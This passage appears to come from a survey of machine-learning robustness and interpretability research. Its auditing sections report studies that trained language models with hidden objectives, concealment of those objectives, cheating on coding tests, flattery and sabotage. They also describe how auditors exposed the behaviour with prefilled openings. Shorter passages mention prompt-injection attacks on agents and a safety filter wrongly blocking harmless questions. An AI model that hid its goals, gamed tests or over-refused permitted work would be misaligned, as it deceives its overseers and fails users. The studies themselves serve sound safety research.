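Feature attribution, a common kind of post-hoc explanation for networks, gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem about attribution methods that are complete and linear, two properties that many researchers consider desirable. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its output for some baseline, such as a typical patient. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sums of the attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

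The difficulty appears even in a model with a single input. Suppose the baseline is 0, the patient's value is 1, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 for this patient. In the first, predicted risk rises steadily and is still rising at 1. In the second, it climbs to 0.8 and then falls, passing through 0.5 at the patient's value. Slightly lowering that value would therefore lower the predicted risk in the first model but raise it in the second. A doctor cannot learn this from the attribution, because completeness requires it to be 0.5 in both cases.

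The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. If the family of models is flexible enough, as neural networks are, conclusions drawn from such attributions can be no better than random guessing. This includes conclusions about how the output responds to small changes and whether the model depends on an irrelevant feature. The theorem doesn't apply to simple families. If the model is a weight times the input, an attribution of 0.5 reveals the weight and therefore the answer.

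Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once the user has stated exactly what they want to know, running the model several times on slightly different inputs often answers the question directly. In the example, the doctor could enter 0.99 in place of 1 and see which way the risk moves. The theorem also describes what can happen across a whole family of models, so attributions may still work well on the networks that training actually produces, though this has to be tested by experiment.

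Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the procedure that a network carries out. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether there is only one such procedure to recover. They studied very small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation and check it against the usual criteria. They found that different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the network's internal activity.

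A simple example shows part of this ambiguity. Suppose an internal node's activation is high only when two earlier nodes are both high. If "high" means true, the node computes "A and B". If "high" means false, the node is false only when both earlier nodes are false, so it computes "A or B". We can't tell from the node alone which reading is right.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict what the network will do and change it reliably. This is a good answer when two explanations agree on every possible input, because engineers would make the same predictions with either. It is less reassuring when researchers have checked the explanations only on the inputs they had, because two explanations can fit all of those inputs and still disagree about one from outside the training distribution, where accidents are most likely.

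### Choosing what to prove

A proof covers only the inputs and the property specified in it. Most certificates for images concern small changes to pixel values, largely because such changes are easy to define. A certificate for tiny changes across the whole picture wouldn't cover a rotated stop sign, or the stickers that made vision systems ignore stop signs by changing a few pixels by a large amount. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set of changes depends on the application, and Yang and colleagues warn that robustness on tidy benchmark collections may create a false sense of security about tasks like steering a car. The ACAS Xu proof covers the network's advice for a given set of sensor readings, but it doesn't guarantee that those readings are correct.

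Choosing the property to prove is just as difficult. Anyone could look at one term of the readable pneumonia model and prove in a minute that asthma never raises the predicted risk of death. If they had required before training that asthma never lower that risk, a verifier would have rejected the model at once. But somebody would have had to think of asthma first, and of the similar patterns that the 1990s team missed.

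## Experiments on how models behave in new conditions

A certificate covers only the changes someone has specified in advance. Nobody can specify everything that differs between two hospitals, so researchers also study robustness by experiment. They train a model in one set of conditions, test it in another and measure how much worse it does.

### Moving a model to a new place

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets for such experiments, with shifts between training and test data that arise in practice. In one, a model learns to recognise tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals and is tested on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In another, the model learns to identify animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and is tested on photographs from other cameras. In a third, the model has to detect toxic online comments, and its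 score is its accuracy on comments about the demographic group for which it does worst.

A lower score after a shift may only mean that the new cases are harder. Heads of wheat, for instance, are harder to pick out in regions where wheat grows densely. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture of old and new cases and tested both models on the same new cases. For the other datasets they used simpler comparisons, such as the model's score on fresh cases from the training conditions. These are five of the ten results:

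| Task | What changed | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue on slides (accuracy) | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals in photographs (F1 score, averaged over species) | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Land use in satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | Year | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Toxic comments (accuracy) | All comments, then the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Completing computer code (accuracy) | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

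Scores fell on all ten WILDS datasets, but Koh and colleagues had chosen those datasets because they showed such drops. They left out several datasets where a real shift did little harm, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places. WILDS therefore shows how large the loss can be, but not how often a shift causes one.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that other researchers had designed to handle shifts. CORAL penalises a network if its activations, the numbers it computes internally, have different averages and correlations for different hospitals. IRM penalises it if the best way to get from those activations to an answer differs between hospitals. Group DRO trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. On the tumour slides, all three did worse than ordinary training, which scored 70.3 percent. On the animal photographs, IRM halved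 the score. The one clear success was Group DRO on the toxic comments, where it raised accuracy on the worst group from 56 to 70 percent. The training data for the comments already contained that group, so the method could give it more weight, whereas the test conditions in the other datasets were at least partly new.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reached much the same conclusion on seven datasets. Earlier papers had reported gains from special methods, but they had used different networks and rules for choosing among trained models. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented ordinary training carefully, it did as well as the best special methods.

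### When a better test score helps

In many cases, building a more accurate model also improved accuracy in new conditions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy in new conditions against its accuracy in familiar ones. After they rescaled both axes with Φ⁻¹, the bell-curve function from the smoothing certificate, the points for most shifts fell close to a straight line. One test compared accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with accuracy on a second set of test photographs that other researchers had gathered by the same procedure. Across 219 models, the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in the new scores. For satellite images, the figure was 98.4 percent.

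Bigger networks, longer training and more data of the same kind moved a model along the line relating accuracy in the original conditions to accuracy in the new ones, but hardly ever off it. Nearly every model lost accuracy in the new conditions, but a developer who knew the line could predict the drop. This relationship is much tighter than one would expect from the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, since their bound only limits how far apart the errors in the two conditions can be.

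The tumour slides did not follow this pattern. Networks with 95 percent accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on slides from the new hospital. Miller and colleagues reduced this spread by training on heavily altered copies of the slides, but they could not remove it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, the models that do better in familiar conditions can even do worse in new ones. A developer without labelled cases from the new setting cannot tell which of these patterns will apply.

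### Equal scores, different models

The spread on the tumour slides is an example of underspecification, meaning that the training data and test score do not determine which of many different models the developer will get. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

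The 50 networks scored almost the same on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which networks would do best on the distorted ones. On average, a pair of networks disagreed on about 16 percent of ordinary photographs and about 51 percent of photographs that showed everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

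D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in medical models. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more from one another on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera type supplied only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied more on one of the darker skin types than chance would easily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

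The asthma rule made the pneumonia model more accurate on its hospital records, so any sufficiently accurate model would have learned it. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, by contrast, the networks that did better in stress tests fitted the ordinary data just as well as the others, and which kind the developer got depended on chance. A developer can therefore train several copies, test them under the conditions that matter and keep the best without losing accuracy on ordinary data, though someone still has to guess which conditions those are.

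### What larger models changed

Most of these experiments used networks that had learned from, at most, a few million pictures. Developers now train on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, and their models do much better on the older tests. These include the commonly used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and similar distortions at five levels of severity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an average failure rate of 56.9 percent for one network trained on the standard ImageNet collection, and 20.3 percent for a much larger network that had learned to match five billion pictures with their captions. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because two caption-trained networks of the same size failed 38.4 and 37.5 percent of the time, although the second had learned from five times as many pictures.

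Some of the improvement comes from the tests getting easier. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found many blurred, noisy and over-compressed pictures in LAION, a public collection of web images, so these distortions are no longer new to a model trained on such data. They designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or reducing it to bent vertical lines. They then tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds. The models scored much lower than on the older distortions and differed more from one another, yet the best of them matched or beat the best people, whereas people had done better in earlier studies of this kind. Larger models have therefore become more robust to strange-looking pictures, though by less than the old tests suggest.

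Specialised tasks have changed less. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a widely used network trained on captioned images, does poorly on the animal and satellite datasets from WILDS without further training on them.

New hospitals also remain a problem. Several groups have trained large general-purpose networks on tissue slides for other developers to build on. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that their activations predict a slide's medical centre more accurately than its type of cancer. Centres stain and scan tissue differently, which caused errors. When a classifier built on one of the networks got a cancer type wrong, it tended to confuse the slide with slides of another cancer from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes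 a later comparison of 20 such networks, with robustness scores between 0.46 and 0.88. Networks with more training data generally scored higher, but none was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the activations did not eliminate the loss of performance at other centres.

Developers can also train a large model on examples in which a shortcut fails. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) did this with two open models that answer questions about pictures. As the training examples covered more kinds of shortcut, the models got better at avoiding kinds they had never seen. They also got worse at questions about ordinary pictures, perhaps because shortcuts usually give the right answer there.

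### Adversarial training in practice

The usual defence against hostile inputs is adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation. Each time the developer adjusts the network's weights, different alterations to the pictures will fool it, so the developer has to search for new ones with every batch. A search typically takes about ten steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as normal training.

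Researchers have published thousands of papers on defences, and many of the defences failed as soon as someone attacked them more skilfully. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests every network with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack. Some use the network's internal weights and others only its outputs, and the network gets credit for a picture only if all four fail. An undefended network usually gets almost nothing right under these attacks.

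In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 networks, the newest from 2024, with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust network for each image dataset. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale, or 4 for ImageNet.

| Pictures | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy | Best undefended network, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
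| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, because the best undefended networks also have better designs and sometimes more data. Bunzel therefore compared each defended network with an undefended one of the same design, or of a similar design if the same one had no score. By this measure, defended networks lose about 8 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three collections, the best network gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack.

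Building bigger networks would improve robustness only slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that with current methods, matching human accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by attacks would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. People label only about 90 percent of these pictures correctly, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

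All these scores are for one kind of change, a small adjustment to every pixel. A network learns to ignore the kind of change used in its adversarial training, but it isn't trained on any other kind. Bending a picture slightly, for example, changes many pixel values by far more than 8 steps, yet a person can still recognise the picture easily. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against such elastic bending gave poor protection against other attacks, and sometimes made networks more vulnerable to them.

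Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against several kinds of change at once in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), but these networks could not compete with specialised ones on more than one kind of attack. Adversarial training can also make networks more vulnerable when no attacker is altering pixels. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested CLIP networks on naturally difficult photographs and on pictures containing misleading words, and found that adversarially trained versions could do worse than the originals. A developer who expects bad weather and unfamiliar cameras therefore shouldn't assume that a high place on the leaderboard will help.

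### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Robustness should be relatively easy to achieve in the board game Go. Its rules define which moves an attacker can make, whereas researchers working with images have to choose which changes to allow, and Go programs have played far better than any human for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a leading free Go program. They froze KataGo so it could no longer learn, then trained a second program only to beat it. During training, the second program could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The trained attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs easily beat the attacker.

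In the winning strategy, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates its position as almost certainly won until a few moves before it loses the whole ring. People can learn the strategy and use it without a computer's help.

Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Millions of ordinary games would not have revealed it, because good players do not normally play that way.

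In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add hand-made positions with such rings to its training. The second was to train an attacker, retrain KataGo against it, and repeat with a new attacker. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind language models, in case the flaw came from the old design. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. The defended programs had evidently learned to handle the particular rings in their training games but had not learned the general idea, which a human player can grasp after a few examples.

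### Skill without the right goal

A robustness test usually measures how much skill a model loses when conditions change. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that a system can keep its skill in new conditions but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which they called goal misgeneralization. Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. They trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and adjusts toward those that earn reward. The program earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right end of every training level.

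The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program dodged monsters and cleared pits as well as before, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward in training, so in this case underspecification left open which of the two goals the program would learn.

The reward was correct, unlike in the case of the cleaning robot that disables its own vision to collect its reward. Checking the reward formula would not have revealed the problem, and neither would testing the program on unseen levels of the usual kind. Even a test in new conditions could have missed the problem if it counted only how often the character survived.

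The experiment worked in other games too. In one, the program used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce during training. In levels with plenty of keys, the program kept collecting more than it could use.

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in as few as 2 percent of the training levels, the program became much more likely to go for it. But they already knew which two goals they had to separate, and they were working with small programs in simple games. "Goal" here is a short description of what a program does across many levels. The experiments show that this kind of failure can happen, but they do not measure how common it is in larger systems.

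### Asking language models again

A user who gets a right answer from a language model may get a wrong one by asking again or by changing a detail. Ordinary tests ask each question once and report an average, so they do not show this. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture's layout, but require the same skill. The researchers gave each of the 544 questions to 18 models six times.

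The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it attempts each of a task's four versions four times. Occasional mistakes lower it sharply. If a model gets one version right in five of six attempts, its accuracy on that version is 83 percent, but its chance of four correct answers is one in three, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those attempts avoid the mistake.

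The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, and averaged 86 percent on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent on the strict score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind it on a single try but 29 points behind on the strict score, at 63 percent. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score would have been about 70 percent. It did better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

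Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. More reasoning before answering did little to reduce these errors. It raised one Google model's strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55 to 98 percent, but its score on vision tasks only from 67 to 70 percent. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model either gave the memorised solution to a well-known puzzle after Kelly and colleagues had changed the key detail, or accepted a false premise.

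These figures do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had answered wrongly. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final comparison came out after question collection ended. One person working without tools got 91 percent of the original questions right, less than the top models, and nobody measured how consistent people are across repeats and variants.

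Small error rates matter more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as web search. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and nothing catches the errors, the whole task succeeds only about 82 percent of the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's accuracy under normal conditions with its accuracy after they make a search tool return an error, reorder the fields in a flight database or rephrase the user's request. A fragile agent may treat a failed search as proof that there was nothing to find, or invent the missing page's contents.

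The score for faults is an agent's accuracy with faults divided by its accuracy without them. An agent that completes 80 percent of tasks normally and 60 percent with faults scores 0.75. One that completes 40 percent either way scores a perfect 1, so the ratio is informative only alongside the accuracy. Kelly and colleagues report that Rabanser's group found that robustness and run-to-run consistency have improved more slowly than accuracy on several agent benchmarks.

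An agent also reads web pages and emails written by strangers, and some of these may contain instructions meant to divert it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats resistance to such instructions as a separate kind of robustness. AgentDojo, a test it describes, records how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes during one, and how often the attack succeeds. All three numbers are necessary because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

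### Declining to answer

Amodei and colleagues proposed that a system could hand unfamiliar cases to a person instead of having to perform well on all of them. In the simplest method, the system declines to answer when the highest of the probabilities that most classifiers attach to their answers falls below a chosen threshold. Overconfidence in new conditions makes this method less reliable.

In 2020, Amita Kamath and colleagues measured how many questions a model could answer if 80 percent of its answers had to be correct. The model had learned to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, and they tested it on a mixture of similar questions and questions from five other sources. When its own probabilities were used to select which questions it answered, it could answer 48 percent. They then trained a second, small model to predict when the first would be wrong, using some examples from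 an unfamiliar source, which did not have to be the source in the test. With the second model's predictions, the system could answer 56 percent. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 45 correctly and 11 wrongly, and leave 44 for a person.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs directly has proved difficult. One approach is to train a model to estimate how probable a picture is, then reject improbable ones. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle pictures. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than the animals and vehicles, even though they had not been trained on any house numbers.

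A system can also partly decline to answer by returning a set of possible answers. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) tests models that do this on three WILDS datasets, including the tumour slides. If the evidence is weak, such a model can return both "tumour" and "no tumour", so the doctor knows to look at the slide.

Language models could decline to answer, but they seldom did in *Humanity's First Exam*, where only about 4 percent of wrong answers avoided a definite reply. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt in 39 percent of their wrong answers, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so it is unclear whether the doubt would help a user. Safety filters also mistakenly blocked 1.6 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts at these harmless questions, which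 lowered its strict score by more than 4 points.

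## Experiments on whether interpretability tools find and fix faults

A test in new conditions can show that a model fails on slides from another hospital, but not which pattern in the slides caused the failure. Interpretability tools are meant to identify that pattern. Researchers usually test these tools by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether a tool helps people find it. They have also tested whether engineers can use such findings to correct a model, and whether the findings hold on new data.

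### Finding shortcuts in image classifiers

The simplest saliency map shows each pixel's gradient, which is how much the network's score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are the two weights, so a model with different weights gets a different map. Gradient maps of deep networks look noisy, and researchers have invented many variants that give cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as it traces the score back through the layers.

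*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. The test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights coarse regions. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map even when every layer was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any learning. A map of a bird's outline looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird", so a person judging by eye could easily accept it.

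A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the outcome of this test depends on the pictures used. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless or that it will find a fault.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a fault in a network by training it to distinguish birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo. Given only the backgrounds, the network still chose the matching class 97 percent of the time. All fifteen methods tested gave maps that emphasised the background. The methods were little help with another common fault, wrong labels in the training data, because a mislabelled training picture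 got nearly the same map as it did when the network had learned it with the correct label.

In that experiment the researchers knew about the shortcut and drew maps for pictures that contained it. An engineer checking a real model usually has neither advantage. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They trained networks to rely on a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and compared them with sound networks.

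When the researchers supplied pictures containing the shortcut, the maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective at revealing the blur. On ordinary pictures without the shortcut, explanations of the faulty networks did not reliably differ from those of the sound ones, so an engineer would have had no reason to suspect a fault. The maps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not depend on it. In an accompanying study, people who had not been warned about the shortcuts failed to detect them with any of the methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure success and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all.

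A saliency map is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular shortcut and can see it in the picture, as was the case in research on COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many had taken their X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks on data of this kind and found that they did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

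Saliency maps showed why, highlighting not only the lungs but also text markers near the edges of the images and the position of the patients' shoulders, both of which differed between the collections. DeGrave and colleagues also trained another network to alter X-rays until they resembled the opposite class, and it changed some of the same features. Finally, they edited X-rays by hand, for example by exchanging the markers, and checked how the predictions changed.

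Here interpretability tools revealed the cause of a real fault in a kind of model that people were proposing for medical use. The test at other hospitals would have exposed the failure without them, but it would not have shown the developers that they needed to fix the way they had assembled their data.

### Tools for looking inside language models

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand activations. The tools for studying these lists look for concepts inside the model, whereas saliency maps look for important parts of the input.

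A probe is a classifier trained on the activations. If h is the list of activations, the usual probe estimates the probability that a text has some property, such as describing a medical emergency, as

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe's weights w and constant b are fitted to examples that people have labelled. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

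A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large stock of parts called features:

rebuilt h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the activations, and fᵢ is a number, zero or more, for how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where the first term measures errors in rebuilding and the second makes it costly to have many features active at once. The hope is that each of the few active features will stand for one idea.

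Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to errors in code or to deception. However, about 65 percent of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues also said they had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully describe the model's computations.

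People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to write a label for each one and then grade the labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that there are no correct labels to compare these with, and that different models often give the same feature contradictory labels.

Steering means changing a model's activations h while it is running, usually by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction v might be one of an autoencoder's features, or the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples. When Templeton and colleagues steered Claude with a feature, its output usually changed in line with the feature's label.

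### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

The best-known test of these tools on a language model was a game with four teams of auditors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers as human judges would. Marks and colleagues generated fictional documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained the chatbot on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the mistakes. It also began to exploit the other five, so it had apparently learned a general tendency to do whatever the documents described reward models as scoring highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

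The auditors knew none of this. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which about one text in 10,000 was a fictional document. The fourth team could only send messages to the model.

| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | An autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | Forced openings, then a feature | 31 |
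| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | Forced openings, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Never found it | More than 70 |

The first team succeeded because a single researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI system with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active. One of these features was also highly active on the fictional documents. The other two successful teams wrote the first words of the model's answer, for example as the start of a private note about what not to mention, and let the model continue. Although the model's training had included attacks of this kind, 11 percent of its continuations of one such opening mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them.

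In this apparent success, the autoencoder may have detected only that the first team's sentence and the documents were both about the behaviour of AI. Marks and colleagues then entered the sentence into an ordinary search program that ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and a fictional document came up in twentieth place, although the search had not used the audited model.

The autoencoder did better than the search in other cases. It connected the fictional documents with conversations in which the model put chocolate into a recipe, which the search usually failed to do. Marks and colleagues also looked at the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation. Of the 83 features active there in more than 90 percent of ordinary chats, two concerned the mistakes of reward models.

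The fourth team could not see inside the model, but it also lacked the training data, so its failure doesn't show that auditors need to see inside a model. The third team had the weights but used only the model's answers and the training data. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle help with such audits, but that they would need more blind trials to know whether it does in practice.

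A single model and four teams of different sizes cannot settle that question. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the audit as often as necessary. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model. Some flatter every user, others invent citations about AI safety, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, then gave the model either weaker or stronger training against revealing it (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

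The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to the model's activations. With this tool, an auxiliary model wrote many varied fragments of text, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Similar tools that wrote forced openings, or had the model write the user's side of a conversation, reached 51.6 and 53.2 percent respectively.

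Tools that used the activations helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent where the planted behaviour came from documents and the training against revealing it was weaker. On models with stronger training against revealing their behaviour, the auditor's success rate was three to four points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Steering models toward honesty lowered the success rate overall, to 22.3 percent, because the steered models often described faults they did not have and the auditor wasted effort investigating them. No tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points for the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against revealing it.

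In some cases a tool produced the right evidence but the auditor failed to use it. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gives the expected answers only for the test cases. An autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for this kind of cheating. On another model, which opposes AI regulation, features about government and regulation raised the auditor's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 runs. With two of the tools that had no access to the model's internals, the auditor succeeded in 15.

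A stronger auditor might make better use of internal evidence, and these results come mainly from one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that deliberately planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops by itself. They cite an experiment by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. This is good evidence that internal access helps, though the method requires the earlier version of the model.

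Auditors can also find faults by reading records of a model's behavior, when the model makes no effort to hide them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage their developer's work. A researcher distinguished these models from two harmless ones by reading transcripts that an automated agent had gathered, although the agent's own summaries pointed to only one of the three.

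### Correcting a fault

A bad rule in the pneumonia model was easy to correct because it was a single term, but engineers may be able to detect a mistake in a language model without knowing how to prevent it.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct missed medical emergencies. A physician wrote 200 of their 400 short cases, with 132 hazards such as drug interactions, allergic reactions and overdoses. The other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of these described a hazard. Three physicians agreed on the correct answers. The models had to decide whether each case needed action, and a program searched their replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

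Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent), yet a probe trained on its activations distinguished hazards from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model represents and what it does.

An AUC and a detection rate are different measures, so subtracting one from the other exaggerates the difference. On overall accuracy, a fairer comparison, the probe scored about 96 percent and the model about 70 percent. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on several hundred of the physicians' answers, while the model was given none.

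The probe may have relied partly on writing style rather than medical content, which would make it another shortcut. The physician wrote half of the messages, and that half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a classifier that only recognised which half a message belonged to would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe also already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing.

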